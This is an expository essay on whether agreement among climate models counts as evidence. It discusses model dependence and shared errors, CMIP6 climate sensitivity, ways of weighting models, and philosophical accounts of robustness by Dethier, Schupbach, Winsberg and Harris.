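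Annan and Hargreaves define independence in a way that fits this picture. Two models' results are conditionally independent, given the truth, if someone who already knew the truth would learn nothing about one result from seeing the other. Suppose a scientist knew that ECS was 3°C and then learned that a British model put it at 5°C. If this would lead the scientist to expect too high a value from a Korean model with the same atmosphere, the two results are not independent. The definition doesn't mention code, and it makes independence relative to what a person knows. Annan and Hargreaves accept the consequence that two results are independent for someone who has no idea how to use one to predict the other. But this doesn't much help people who rely on agreement among climate models, since they know that the models share errors.

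Models can also produce similar output because they are accurate. Annan and Hargreaves point out that the difference between two models can't exceed the sum of their errors. If each is within half a degree of the true temperature, they must be within one degree of each other. A method that treats all similarity as dependence will therefore penalize accurate models.

### What one shared assumption does to unanimity

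The earlier example of a shared flaw used models that were each right only 60% of the time, but a shared flaw can also weaken the evidence from agreement among better models. Suppose that each of ten models indicates hypothesis H with probability 0.9 if H is true and 0.3 if H is false. If the models' results are independent given whether H is true, the likelihood ratio for all ten indicating H is 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Someone who initially gave H a probability of 20% should then be more than 99.99% sure of it.

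Now add a 10% chance that all the models rely on an assumption that makes them indicate H whether or not it is true. With the remaining 90% probability, they behave independently as before. For n models that all indicate H, the likelihood ratio becomes

(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9ⁿ) ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3ⁿ)

For ten models, this is about 4.1, and the probability of H rises from 20% to only 51%.

| Number of models, all indicating H | Likelihood ratio if independent | Likelihood ratio with a 10% chance of the shared assumption |
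|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 81 | 6.4 |
| 6 | 729 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 4.1 |
| 20 | about 3.5 billion | 2.1 |

The ratio peaks at four models and then falls. With four models, the probability of mistaken agreement is already down to 10.7%, and adding more can't bring it below 10%. But each extra model makes correct agreement less likely, because each has a 10% chance of missing H when H is true. If H is true, twenty independent models with this error rate would all agree on it only about 12% of the time.

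It follows, oddly, that nine models out of ten indicating H would be much better evidence than all ten doing so. The assumption makes every model indicate H, so one model that doesn't proves that the assumption isn't at work, and the likelihood ratio for nine out of ten is about 2,800. That number shouldn't be taken literally. Real shared errors push models toward a result without forcing it, so one model that disagrees proves much less. But some disagreement on other matters is a good sign, because it shows that the models can give different answers.

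Scientists would gain more from checking the shared assumption than from adding models. If they could reduce from 10% to 1% the chance that it determines the models' results, the ratio for the same ten models would rise from 4.1 to about 35.

That chance depends on H. A shared error would have to be very large and push in one direction to make every model wrongly predict warming. Jewson and Hawkins (2018) note in *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty* that the usual complaints about the models, such as heavy tuning and shared methods, give no particular reason to suspect that the models run too warm or too cold. The complaints therefore give no specific reason to doubt that temperatures will rise, but they do make it hard to know how far the truth might lie from the models' average. A modest shared error would be enough to make all the models wrong about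 whether ECS exceeds 3.5°C, or whether summers in Spain will warm by more than 4°C.

### Models that run hot

The high-sensitivity models in CMIP6 show how related models can distort an ensemble. In Merrifield and colleagues' sample, 17 of the 37 CMIP6 models have an ECS above 4°C, the top of the IPCC's likely range, compared with 5 of the 29 CMIP5 models. Treating these shares as probabilities would imply that the chance of such a high sensitivity rose from 17% to 46% between CMIP5 and CMIP6.

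Part of that increase came from counting related models separately. Merrifield and colleagues randomly selected one model from each family and repeated the draw 10,000 times. On average, the median ECS for CMIP6 fell by 0.43°C, to 3.44°C. The same procedure lowered the CMIP5 median by only 0.11°C, so it removed more than 60% of the difference between the two medians. Kuma's code-based weights also lower the CMIP6 average, but by less, about 0.25°C. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium attributes most of the rise in average sensitivity to the six Hadley models and about six models from the largest family.

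Removing duplicates hardly moved the top of the distribution, however, and at least two of the 19 groups in CMIP6 still have an ECS above 5°C. Family trees show that a high value has been counted several times, but scientists have to compare the models with the real climate to find out whether it is wrong. Merrifield and colleagues do this with low clouds over the middle latitudes of the Southern Hemisphere. Models with too little of this cloud today lack something that would offset part of the future warming, so they score worse. Katzenberger and colleagues cite a study with a similar result, in which weighting models by performance reduced projected warming because some of the hottest models simulated the present less well.

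### Regional models and European summers

For local detail, scientists often run a regional model, which covers a limited area on a finer grid and takes the conditions at its edges from a global model. Katzenberger and colleagues note that errors in the global model can pass into the regional one, so regional models that use the same global model are not independent, even if their code is independent. Regional models can also share errors of their own.

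Many of the regional models used to project European summers left out changes in aerosols. As Europe reduces its air pollution, more sunlight reaches the ground, and a model with constant aerosols misses the extra warming. Many also left out a response by plants. When the air contains more carbon dioxide, plants can take in what they need through narrower pores, so they lose less water, and the reduced evaporation means less cooling on a hot day. Each omission leads a model to understate summer warming, so a dozen regional models that share both will agree on a figure that is too low.

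The finer grid did not prevent this. Global models that included the two processes were more reliable on this point, although they represent mountains and coastlines much more crudely. Scientists found the problem because the two kinds of model differed, and could not have found it by checking the regional models against one another.

### The missing ocean pattern

Since about 1980, the eastern tropical Pacific and much of the Southern Ocean have cooled slightly or warmed very little, while most climate models simulate clear warming in both regions. Scientists have not settled why the simulations and observations differ. Internal variability may have produced the observed pattern, in which case even a perfect model would rarely reproduce it in the right decades. Alternatively, the pattern may be partly a response to human influence that nearly all the models get wrong. That would be the most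 troubling kind of shared error, because models from different families would have it.

The pattern of ocean warming also affects global predictions. When the western Pacific warms more than the east, low clouds tend to increase over the cooler eastern waters and reflect more sunlight, which temporarily slows global warming. Models with more warming since the 1970s also tend to have higher sensitivity, so some researchers have estimated ECS from the warming observed over that period. But this relationship holds among models partly because their recent warming has much the same geographical pattern as their long-term warming. If the real ocean has been following a different, temporary pattern, the method will underestimate ECS, even if the models fit the relationship closely.

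This is an example of an emergent constraint, a relationship across an ensemble of models between something scientists can observe now and something they want to predict. Katzenberger and colleagues warn that such constraints can produce overconfident predictions. The models here agree on how two quantities are related, but they can all be wrong about that, just as they can all be wrong about a single number.

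### How scientists weight and select models

Most studies still give every model equal weight, according to Katzenberger and colleagues' 2026 guide. This gives more total weight to centers that submit several versions of one model. The guide describes several alternatives but recommends none for all purposes, partly because scientists have no generally accepted definition of model independence.

In 2017, Reto Knutti and colleagues proposed a widely used method for weighting models that accounts for both accuracy and duplication. It scores each model on how well it matches observations, then divides the score by one plus the sum of the model's similarities to all the others, where similarity runs from 0 for an unrelated model to 1 for a copy. Three identical models would each have their score divided by three, so together they would count as one.

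The results depend on what researchers compare. Some prefer to measure similarity in code, which can reveal common components that don't show up in the output, but code is hard to compare across programming languages and some of it is proprietary. Similarity in output is easier to measure but risks penalizing models that agree because they are accurate. Merrifield and colleagues reduce this risk by using different quantities to judge independence and performance. Performance scores are also limited because how well a model simulates the past is only weakly related to how much change it projects.

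Researchers who can't process the whole archive choose a subset. The guide suggests starting with at least five models, because several studies found that errors shrink quickly up to about that number and slowly after it. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium chose 16 models for its Canadian projections, covering 10 of the 14 model families it counts. Selecting models by their closeness to the average is riskier, because discarding those that disagree makes the rest look more unanimous without making them any more likely to be right. According to the guide, the IPCC's third assessment, in 2001, left out two models because they projected extreme warming.

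Weighting can correct for duplicate models but not for an error that every model makes. To allow for shared errors, statisticians widen the range of uncertainty beyond the spread of the models. Jewson and Hawkins derive a simple rule for how much to widen it. If every pair of models has correlation r, the variance estimated from their spread should be divided by 1 − r. A correlation of 0.5 makes the range about 1.4 times as wide, 0.75 doubles it, and 0.99 makes it ten times as wide. They tried values up to 0.75 on projections of British temperature, but considered it effectively impossible to estimate the right one. They suggest tuning each model only to data from before a date such as 1980, running it forward, and checking whether the models miss the later observations in the same direction. This would still test the models over a few decades at most.

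Sansom, Stephenson and Bracegirdle (2019), in *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations*, separate the models' common error, which is the difference between the real climate and a representative model at the center of the ensemble, from the differences between models. They assume that the common error is proportional to the differences between models, with a multiplier κ of at least 1. Setting κ to 1 treats the Earth as if it were another model in the ensemble, and larger values allow for processes that every model leaves out. Scientists could in principle estimate the historical part of the common error from an extremely long series of observations, but they have no observations of the future, so they have to choose κ by judgment.

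## Can models that are not independent still confirm a claim by agreeing?

In *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling* (2024), Dethier argues that models can share many assumptions and still strongly confirm a claim by agreeing on it, provided that the alternative is simply that the claim is false. This matters in climate science because the models share so much that their agreement would be weak evidence if only agreement among independent models counted. Dethier thinks agreement usually fails to confirm a claim at the frontier of climate research because scientists there are choosing between claims that could both be true, rather than because the models share assumptions.

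### The joint likelihood ratio

Dethier takes a formula from the philosopher Wayne Myrvold. It splits the likelihood ratio for a whole set of results into a part for how strongly each result favors the hypothesis by itself and a part for how the results depend on one another:

P(E | H) ÷ P(E | A) = [S(E, H) ÷ S(E, A)] × [P(e₁ | H) ÷ P(e₁ | A)] × … × [P(eₙ | H) ÷ P(eₙ | A)]

H is the hypothesis and A is the alternative, which may simply be that H is false. The symbols e₁ to eₙ stand for the results of the n models, such as the fact that the first model indicates H, and E stands for all of those results together. The left side is the joint likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence from the whole ensemble. Each of the last n factors is the likelihood ratio for one model's result. S measures similarity:

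S(E, H) = P(E | H) ÷ [P(e₁ | H) × … × P(eₙ | H)]

S(E, H) is the probability of getting all the results together if H is true, divided by what that probability would be if the results were independent. S(E, A) is the same ratio calculated on the assumption that A is true. S equals 1 when the results are independent and exceeds 1 when they tend to occur together.

Suppose two models each indicate H with probability 0.6 if H is true and 0.4 if it is false, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If they are independent, the similarity term S is 1 whether or not H is true, and the joint ratio is 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25. If the second model is a copy of the first, S is 0.6 ÷ 0.36 (about 1.67) when H is true and 0.4 ÷ 0.16 (2.5) when H is false. Dividing the first value by the second gives about 0.67, and multiplying this by 2.25 gives a joint ratio of 1.5, the same as for one model alone.

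Both similarity terms equal 1 when the models are independent, but only their ratio affects how strongly agreement supports H. If the models' results are equally similar whether or not H is true, the terms cancel, and agreement supports H as strongly as it would if the models were independent. Dependence weakens the evidence only if it makes the results more similar when H is false than when H is true.

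### Convergence and weak variation

Dethier gives two conditions that together guarantee that the results confirm H. The results converge on H if each of them is more probable given H than given A. They are weakly varied if

S(E, A) ÷ S(E, H) < [P(e₁ | H) ÷ P(e₁ | A)] × … × [P(eₙ | H) ÷ P(eₙ | A)]

In words, the loss from dependence must be smaller than the combined strength of the individual results. Convergence makes the right side greater than 1, so the condition can hold despite some dependence. Even the two identical models meet it, since the left side is 1.5 and the right side is 2.25. The three models in the earlier example, which always err together when H is false, do not meet it, since the left side is 13.5 and the right side is about 3.4.

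Weak variation, rearranged, just states that the joint likelihood ratio is greater than 1, which means the results confirm H. The argument therefore depends entirely on this condition, and Dethier has to argue directly that real climate models are unlikely to violate it.

### Ten weak models

To show how little agreement needs, Dethier imagines ten models, each 1.5 times as likely to indicate H if H is true as if it is false. A scale that statisticians use rates evidence of that strength as barely worth mentioning. Dethier also supposes that not-H explains the clustering of the models' results five times better than H does, which makes the ratio of the similarity terms 0.2. The joint likelihood ratio is then

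0.2 × 1.5¹⁰ = 0.2 × 57.7 ≈ 12

which counts as strong evidence on the same scale. Someone who began with even odds on H should end up about 92% sure of it, and someone who began at 20% should end up at about 74%.

Dethier calls these assumptions arbitrary but, if anything, too pessimistic. That may be true of the 1.5, but the 0.2 is more optimistic than it looks. Six independent models of the same quality would give a joint ratio of 1.5⁶, or about 11, so Dethier treats the ten models as equivalent to about six independent ones. When Pennell and Reichler left the models' average error in their calculation, 24 real models were equivalent to only three or four. The table shows how the result changes if the ten models depend on one another more or less than Dethier supposes.

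| What the ten models are worth | Ratio of similarity terms | Joint likelihood ratio | Probability of H, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent models | 1 | 58 | 98% |
| About six independent models (Dethier's example) | 0.2 | 12 | 92% |
| Three independent models | 0.059 | 3.4 | 77% |
| One model and nine copies of it | 0.026 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Nothing | 0.017 | 1 | 50% |

The figure of 0.2 does not come from a measurement, and it would be far smaller if the shared error were strong enough. In the earlier example of 11 models with a 5% chance of a shared flaw, it is about 0.02, and the joint likelihood ratio is only 1.07.

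That is still greater than 1. A flaw that makes models indicate H whether or not H is true can remove nearly all the value of their agreement, but it can't turn the agreement into evidence against H. Dethier's argument is therefore good support for the view that agreement among reasonable models confirms H to some degree. It is much weaker support for a large increase in confidence, and Parker's conclusion was only about significant increases.

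### Are the models better than chance?

Agreement among models fails to confirm a claim H only if at least one model is so bad that scientists should become less confident in H when that model indicates it. The requirement that no model be this bad is weaker than the one in Condorcet's theorem. A model that indicates H with probability 0.9 when H is true and 0.8 when H is false meets the weaker requirement, even though it is usually wrong when H is false.

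Dethier accepts Parker's point that all climate models omit and simplify processes, but thinks it shows only that the models are imprecise. If a simplified model gives an ECS of 3°C, the true value is probably within some margin of 3°C. Doubtful simplifications are a reason to widen the margin or shift it to one side, but not usually a reason to think the true value is nowhere near 3°C.

There are exceptions. If scientists knew that a missing process would add 3°C to ECS, a model's estimate of 2°C would suggest a true value of about 5°C, and would count against the hypothesis that ECS is between 1.5 and 4.5°C. Dethier acknowledges that regional modeling has cases like this, and cites work on the European projections that left out aerosol changes and plant responses. But Dethier thinks scientists need specific evidence of an error that large before they suspect one.

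Parker claims only that the evidential status of the models' results on unsettled long-term questions is largely unknown, not that the models are worse than chance. Someone who accepts Parker's claim should suspend judgment about whether agreement is evidence.

Dethier replies that if the models were worse than chance, alone or together, scientists would probably have found out, because they test models while building them, compare them with one another and check them against observations. Dethier also cites research in which errors are larger when the models' results differ more, the opposite of what we would expect if models tended to agree on falsehoods. Dethier concludes that a reasonable person may count agreement as evidence, though a more cautious one could still suspend judgment.

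*Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models* (Knutti, Furrer and colleagues, 2009) compared surface temperatures in CMIP models with a reanalysis for 1980 to 1999, and found that the largest errors tended to be where the models differed most from one another. This is a geographic pattern in the present climate, and it doesn't show how often models are right when they agree on a prediction.

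The same comparison also gave reasons for doubt. Knutti and colleagues found that about half of the typical error would remain even after averaging infinitely many models of the same quality. If the errors of every pair of models have correlation ρ, the error of the average can fall only to √ρ times that of a single model, so half the error remaining corresponds to a ρ of about 0.25. Averaging reduced the most extreme errors least, which suggests that many models misrepresent the same processes.

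At most places on land, models' accuracy on present temperature accounted for less than 20% of the differences in their projected warming, so passing such checks is weak evidence about predictions. Even when a comparison shows that something is wrong with a model, it is also hard to find out what. *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons* (O'Loughlin 2023) examines why.

### The record on recent trends

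Changes that have already happened are a better test. In *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations*, Simpson, Shaw and colleagues (2025) compared 27 observed climate trends with model simulations of the same period. They classed ten as successes for the models, including the rise in global temperature and in the total water vapor in the atmosphere. In seven more, the models got the direction right but not the size. Six were mismatches, and four were too uncertain to judge. Most of these simulations used observed forcings, so they are not forecasts.

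This record mostly supports Dethier on convergence, since models usually get the direction of a change right. The seven partial successes also fit the view that errors make models imprecise without making them useless. For example, most simulations overestimate how much the lower atmosphere over the tropics has warmed, but they are right that it has warmed.

However, some of the mismatches are cases where models agreed on the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, the kind of question on which Dethier expects agreement to work best. Warmer air can hold more water vapor. *Observed humidity trends in dry regions contradict climate models* reports that water vapor increased, on average, over the world's arid and semi-arid regions during the last four decades in all the model simulations, but not in the observations.

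Most simulations also fail to reproduce the observed pattern of ocean temperature change in the tropical Pacific. Simpson and colleagues examined 495 simulations, and only one had a trend in the west-east temperature difference as strong as the average trend in one set of observations. Only 20 had a trend at least as strong as the lowest in that set.

A June 2026 conference summary from CMIP (2026) describes one possible cause that many models share. These models tend to produce a second band of tropical rain, in the southeastern Pacific, that doesn't exist in reality, and this may stop changes at higher latitudes from cooling the tropical ocean. Models with finer grids have less of this error and simulate the recent trend better, but researchers have tried them in only a few cases so far.

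As Dethier would expect, observations did expose these problems, though only after decades. But scientists can't use the review to calculate how often models agree mistakenly. Simpson and colleagues warn that mismatches are probably easier to publish than successes, and that researchers who test enough trends will find some mismatches by chance. Some mismatches also come from flaws in the observations. Cold extremes in northern winters once seemed to be increasing, contrary to the models, but the increase disappeared when researchers accounted for changes in measurement coverage.

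### Choosing between overlapping ranges

Even if the models were excellent, scientists couldn't use their agreement to choose between two overlapping ranges. If every model puts ECS between 1.5 and 4.5°C, they all also put it between 1.0 and 5.0°C, and between −100 and 100°C. If agreement on a range raised its odds relative to the others, it would have to do so for each of the three, which is impossible.

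Even when all the models' results fall within two ranges, their distribution can affect how probable one range is relative to the other. Suppose a scientist initially gives the range from 1.5 to 4.5°C a probability of 60% and the range from 1.0 to 5.0°C a probability of 80%. If ten models then give results close to 3°C, those probabilities might rise to 90% and 95%. The wider range is still more probable because it contains the narrower one, but the gap between them has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 5. If all ten results were just below 4.5°C instead, they would still fall within both ranges. But values slightly above 4.5°C would now look more plausible, so the gap could widen.

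Methods that are not independent can still confirm a claim by agreeing if scientists know how accurate each method is. Suppose three methods put a quantity at 2.5, 3.0 and 3.4, and scientists know that each is accurate to within 1. The true value must then lie between 2.4 and 3.5, the only range that fits all three results. Jean Perrin could reason roughly like this about measurements of Avogadro's number, but nobody knows the margins of error of climate models well enough to do the same with them.

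Much research on ECS is about choosing between overlapping ranges. In 2013, the IPCC lowered the bottom of its likely range from 2.0 to 1.5°C and kept the top at 4.5°C. Agreement among models could not have justified this change, and the models did not all fall within the new range, since the highest estimate was 4.7°C by the IPCC's figures.

Dethier concludes that the main problem is looking for agreement, rather than the models themselves, and that statistical methods should get more information from the models. These methods use information that checking for agreement leaves out, but they can't detect an error that shifts every model's results.

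Some philosophers also doubt that scientists can assign the probabilities that these methods and Myrvold's formula require. They hold that a climate model describes a possible outcome without indicating its probability. Dethier (2023), in *Against "Possibilist" Interpretations of Climate Models*, objects that this view conflicts with successful scientific practice and can't correct for known biases. Katzav, in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, defends the view against Dethier. If Katzav is right, scientists have no well-founded numbers to put into the formula, and Dethier's example with ten models is only an illustration.

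### Which climate claims benefit

Agreement is better evidence against distant alternatives than against close ones. If the true ECS were 4.6°C, models with small errors could all put it between 1.5 and 4.5°C. They would be much less likely to do so if it were 10°C.

The core claims therefore benefit most from agreement, because only a very large shared error could make every model wrong about them. Scientists already consider these claims settled, but Dethier suggests that agreement may still help answer the public's questions, which more often have yes-or-no answers.

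All the models in the IPCC's 2013 report put ECS above 2°C, which is some evidence that it is. But some put it above 4°C and others below, and agreement among the models can't determine where a likely range should begin and end.

Regional claims can also take a yes-or-no form, such as whether monsoon rain will increase over South Asia, so Dethier's argument can apply to them. But Dethier's presumption that the models are better than chance applies only where scientists have no specific evidence of a serious error. Scientists do have such evidence for some regional claims, such as those about humidity in dry regions and European summers. If a projection depends on a process that most models are known to get wrong, their agreement on it deserves little weight.

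## Does agreement count because it rules out other explanations?

When scientists suspect that a result comes from one badly represented process, they can check whether it still appears in a model that represents the process differently. The philosopher Jonah Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), built a general account of robustness on this kind of test. On this account, a new way of detecting a result supports a hypothesis when it rules out a rival explanation of the earlier detections. The methods don't have to be independent of one another and can be alike in almost every respect, as long as they differ in the one that the rival explanation depends on.

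### From pollen to molecules

Schupbach's main example began in 1827, when the botanist Robert Brown looked at pollen grains in water through a microscope and saw them moving. Brown checked that currents and evaporation were not the cause, then guessed that the motion was peculiar to one plant, *Clarkia pulchella*, whose pollen is unusually large and cylindrical. But the pollen of other plants moved too. Other possible explanations were that pollen had some sexual drive, or that living matter had some vital force. Brown then saw the same motion in powdered minerals, including a piece of the Sphinx, which ruled out both ideas.

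Over the following decades, other experimenters changed the liquid, the container, the lighting and the way they suspended the particles, and the motion persisted. In 1905 Einstein proposed that molecules in the liquid caused it by striking the particles. The physicist Jean Perrin tested this explanation experimentally and also cited the earlier experiments in its favor. If the motion came neither from the particles nor from anything outside the liquid, it had to come from movements within the liquid.

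These experiments were far from independent. Someone who tests pollen in water and then stone dust in water uses the same liquid, microscope and lamp, and a flaw in any of them could spoil both results. Schupbach sees no reason to think Perrin's argument would have been better if the experiments had been less alike. Stone dust was useful because it differed from pollen in the one way that mattered to the rival explanation.

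### Schupbach's conditions

Schupbach gives five conditions for a new detection to add support. First, scientists have already detected the result in at least one way. Second, both the hypothesis they want to support, H, and a rival, H′, explain those detections. Third, H and H′ compete, either because they can't both be true or because accepting H′ would leave nothing for H to explain. Fourth, H would strongly explain finding the result with another method, while H′ would strongly explain not finding it. Fifth, scientists use that method and find the result.

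In Perrin's case, the earlier detections are the movements of pollen, H is that something in the liquid moves the grains, and H′ is that pollen moves itself. Both could be true, but either would be enough to explain why pollen moves. Stone dust also moved, which should happen if H is true but not if only H′ is true.

To make "strongly explains" precise, Schupbach uses a measure developed with Jan Sprenger:

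explanatory power of h over e = [P(h | e) − P(h | not-e)] ÷ [P(h | e) + P(h | not-e)]

This equals 1 when h guarantees e, 0 when h makes no difference to e, and −1 when h guarantees that e is false. The fourth condition requires values close to 1, so the new detection must be almost certain if H is true and almost impossible if H′ is true. Schupbach proves that a detection meeting the conditions raises the probability of H when H and H′ can't both be true, and argues that it usually does so when both can be true.

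The size of the increase depends on how plausible the rival explanation was. For simplicity, this example assumes that only one explanation can be true. After the pollen experiments, someone might give a probability of 30% to movements in the liquid, 50% to a drive in pollen, and 20% to other causes, such as the lighting, that would move stone dust just as well. When the stone dust moves, the drive in pollen is ruled out, so movements in the liquid rise to 60% and the other causes to 40%. If the drive in pollen had started at only 5% and the other causes at 65%, movements in the liquid would have risen to about 32%.

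Testing a hundred more kinds of pollen would have helped very little, because a drive within the pollen would explain those results too. For the same reason, adding another regional model that also left out changes in aerosols would not have revealed the error in the projections of European summers.

The fourth condition is stricter than it looks. Even if pollen has a drive of its own, that doesn't imply that stone dust will stay still; it only gives no reason to expect the dust to move. The philosopher of science Margherita Harris points out in the doctoral thesis *Conceptualizing Uncertainty* (2021) that the condition holds only if anyone who accepts H′ would also dismiss every other cause that could move the dust. Dismissing other causes is fairly reasonable for dust in still water, but less so for a climate model, where several parts of the program may each be enough to produce a result.

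### Winsberg's application to climate sensitivity

Schupbach holds that the account fits models as well as experiments. Eric Winsberg (2021), in *What does robustness teach us in climate science*, argues that it offers the best way to understand varied evidence about the climate. Winsberg's example, from the 2018 book *Philosophy and Climate Science*, is a simulation that puts ECS above 2°C. ECS may really be above 2°C, but the result might also come from the coarse grid. If scientists halve the size of the grid boxes twice and ECS stays above 2°C each time, the grid becomes a much less likely explanation. The result could still come from how the model parameterizes clouds, so they replace the cloud scheme with a rival one. If ECS is still above 2°C, Winsberg counts another explanation as eliminated.

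Winsberg accepts that deciding how many cloud schemes are enough takes judgment. Scientists also have to make that judgment separately for each hypothesis. The same set of models might rule out the main alternatives to the claim that ECS is above 2°C but none of the alternatives to a claim about rainfall in Spain.

Harris considers the grid test irrelevant, since scientists already know that finer grids would help but lack the computing time to use them. They need to know whether agreement among today's models provides any evidence, and those models differ in their cloud schemes.

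### Harris's objection

Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, argues that Schupbach's account does not apply even to Winsberg's simple example of the two cloud schemes. Einstein's hypothesis explains what Brown saw because molecules striking a grain of pollen make it move. But according to Harris, the real value of ECS doesn't make a computer program print a particular number, since the same program would print the same number if the real ECS were 1°C.

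To explain the output, H must therefore also include the claim that the models are good enough to tell whether ECS is above 2°C. Harris compares this to a bathroom scale, where a person's weight explains the reading only if the scale works. Schupbach had made a similar point about predator-prey models, arguing that a biological principle explains the models' behavior only if the models are accurate.

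The comparison with the scale also makes the difference between models and experiments look smaller, because experimenters rely on their instruments too. Dethier argues in *The Unity of Robustness* that the strength of the support from agreement depends on exactly the same factors in both cases. But Harris's objection depends only on the addition to H, so it doesn't require a sharp difference between models and experiments.

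Harris also requires that the models be adequate for a reason, not by luck. A model might assume that the liver breaks down a drug when the kidneys do, and still happen to predict the right concentration in the blood. H is now the claim that ECS is above 2°C and that both models are adequate, not by luck, for finding out whether it is. For H′, Harris suggests that the first cloud scheme is necessary for the result, so that a model with a different scheme would not produce it.

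Schupbach's account requires both H and H′ to have a probability above zero, but the two cloud schemes make incompatible assumptions about the climate, which leaves one hypothesis or the other at zero. Someone who thinks the difference between the schemes affects whether ECS comes out above 2°C will think that at most one of the models can be adequate, except by luck, and so will give H a probability of zero. Someone who thinks the difference has no such effect can accept that both models are adequate, but must then expect them to give the same answer. That person gives H′ a probability of zero, so the second model's agreement rules out nothing.

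### Two rooms of witnesses

Harris illustrates the dilemma with a murder investigation. At most one person in Room A saw the murder, and everyone else there can only guess or lie. If two people in Room A name the same suspect, the investigator can't explain their agreement by supposing that both saw the murder. In Room B, either everyone saw the murder or nobody did, and they have all committed to giving the same answer. Once the investigator has heard one person in Room B, hearing the others provides no further evidence.

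Schupbach's account gives no value to agreement in Room B, and Harris thinks that is correct. Room A is a problem for the account because agreement there can be good evidence without the investigator having to explain why people agree. Suppose that exactly one of five people is a truthful witness, that the other four guess independently among four suspects, and that each suspect is initially equally likely to be guilty. The probability that suspect 1 is guilty rises from 25% to 40% when one person names suspect 1, to 55% when a second does, and to 100% when all five have, because one of the five must be the witness.

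Harris suggests that agreement among climate models might work similarly, since as more models agree, it becomes more likely that at least one of them is adequate. This resembles an argument Parker examined, that a prediction is probably true if every simulation indicates it and at least one simulation is probably correct. Both arguments are weak if there is little reason to think the group includes a reliable member. If there is only a 50% chance that Room A contains a witness, five matching answers raise the probability of guilt only to about 63%. Harris acknowledges that scientists would need some idea of what an adequate model could look like and how well their ensemble covers the possibilities.

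*Idealizations and Partitions* defends relying on agreement among idealized models in some cases where their assumptions together cover all the possibilities. For example, prey either can or can't hide from predators, so if a result follows on both assumptions, it doesn't matter which is true. Climate modelers can't cover the possibilities for clouds this way, because nobody can write a complete list of the schemes for representing them.

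### What someone who is unsure can learn

Many climate scientists fit neither side of Harris's dilemma, because before they run the second model they don't know whether the choice of cloud scheme matters. Harris agrees that this is common but denies that it helps. According to Harris, a scientist who is unsure about the cloud schemes is like an investigator who doesn't know whether the room is A or B but still knows that one of the two necessary hypotheses is missing.

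This step is a mistake. Someone who knows only that a coin has either two heads or two tails can find out which by tossing it once, although someone who was already certain would learn nothing. Similarly, a scientist who is unsure whether the difference between the cloud schemes matters can give some probability to H, which requires that it doesn't, and some to H′, which requires that it does. The second model will agree if H is true and won't if H′ is true. All five of Schupbach's conditions can then hold.

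Parker applies Schupbach's account to a real case, the records of global temperature. Several teams estimate from thermometer readings that 2020 was more than 1°C warmer than the average for 1880 to 1899. They may agree because their methods are accurate and the warming is real. But some people who doubt the warming have suggested that cities and badly placed weather stations distort the readings on land, that the teams correct the readings in a biased way, or that researchers manipulate the data.

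People who shared some of these doubts started a project called Berkeley Earth, which corrected the readings by a quite different method and found very similar warming. Another group made a reanalysis without any thermometer readings from land, using air pressure, sea surface temperatures and some data on the atmosphere's composition. It also showed similar warming over land. These results make the rival explanations much less plausible.

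The different methods of correction can't all be exactly right, but they can all be accurate enough for this question, and researchers could reasonably have been unsure beforehand whether the choice of method would matter. Agreement can therefore rule out a rival explanation even when the methods rest on incompatible assumptions. But the temperature teams had an advantage over climate modelers, because their critics had named a few specific errors to check, whereas nobody has a complete list of what could be wrong with a cloud scheme.

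In the 2021 thesis, Harris had considered the case of a scientist who gives some probability to both hypotheses, calling it a "glaring" objection. Harris replied that incompatible models can both be adequate only if they are bound to give the same result whether or not that result is true, so H must also include this condition. The truth about ECS might then explain which result the models agree on, but not why they agree.

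The second model still eliminates H′, but that reply points to a limit on how much the elimination shows. Both models might share some other error that puts ECS above 2°C whichever cloud scheme they use. The table gives an invented example with all three possibilities.

| Possibility | Probability after the first model | Probability after the second model agrees | Chance that ECS is above 2°C in this case |
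|---|---|---|---|
| Both models are adequate and ECS is above 2°C (H) | 40% | 57% | 100% |
| The first cloud scheme produced the result (H′) | 30% | 0% | 50% |
| Both models share an error that produces the result | 30% | 43% | 50% |

Overall, the probability that ECS is above 2°C rises from 70% to 79%, so agreement supports the claim. But the probability of a shared error also rises, from 30% to 43%. If H had started at 5% and the shared error at 65%, agreement would have raised the probability that ECS is above 2°C by only about one percentage point. It could even have lowered that probability if the shared error were the kind that usually makes models overestimate ECS. Evidence for H therefore need not be evidence for each of its parts, although Harris assumes it is.

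Schupbach's account could therefore still apply to climate models, despite the dilemma. But trying a new cloud scheme can only rule out the old scheme as the cause of the result. It can't show whether the two models are both adequate or share the same error.

In *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, Aki Lehtinen defends the idea that modelers can learn from agreement when they are unsure whether an assumption matters, though the paper doesn't reply to Harris's 2025 article. Lehtinen objects that Schupbach's account works only for trivial changes, because modelers who are nearly certain that the next model will agree must already think the change irrelevant. But Schupbach requires only that agreement be nearly certain if H is true. The scientist in the table meets this requirement while giving the second model only a 70% chance of agreeing.

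Lehtinen proposes two rules instead. Modelers should become more confident that an assumption is needed for a result when they derive the result from a new combination of assumptions that includes it, and less confident when they derive the result without it. These rules alone support only a conclusion about the models, namely that the result depends on the assumptions they share. A claim about the world also requires observational evidence that bears on those assumptions.

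### Models that differ in many ways at once

Winsberg's example changes one feature of a model at a time, but the models in CMIP differ in their grids, cloud schemes, oceans and much else at once. O'Loughlin objected in 2021 that comparing such models doesn't isolate a rival explanation that scientists could rule out. If two of them put ECS above 2°C, the result might come from the cloud scheme in one and from the ocean in the other. O'Loughlin accepted that Winsberg's reasoning could work in principle, but not that it describes how scientists compare models. Harris agrees with this criticism and thinks it doesn't go far enough. But Harris's dilemma leaves out the scientist who is unsure, so O'Loughlin's criticism is the more serious one for CMIP.

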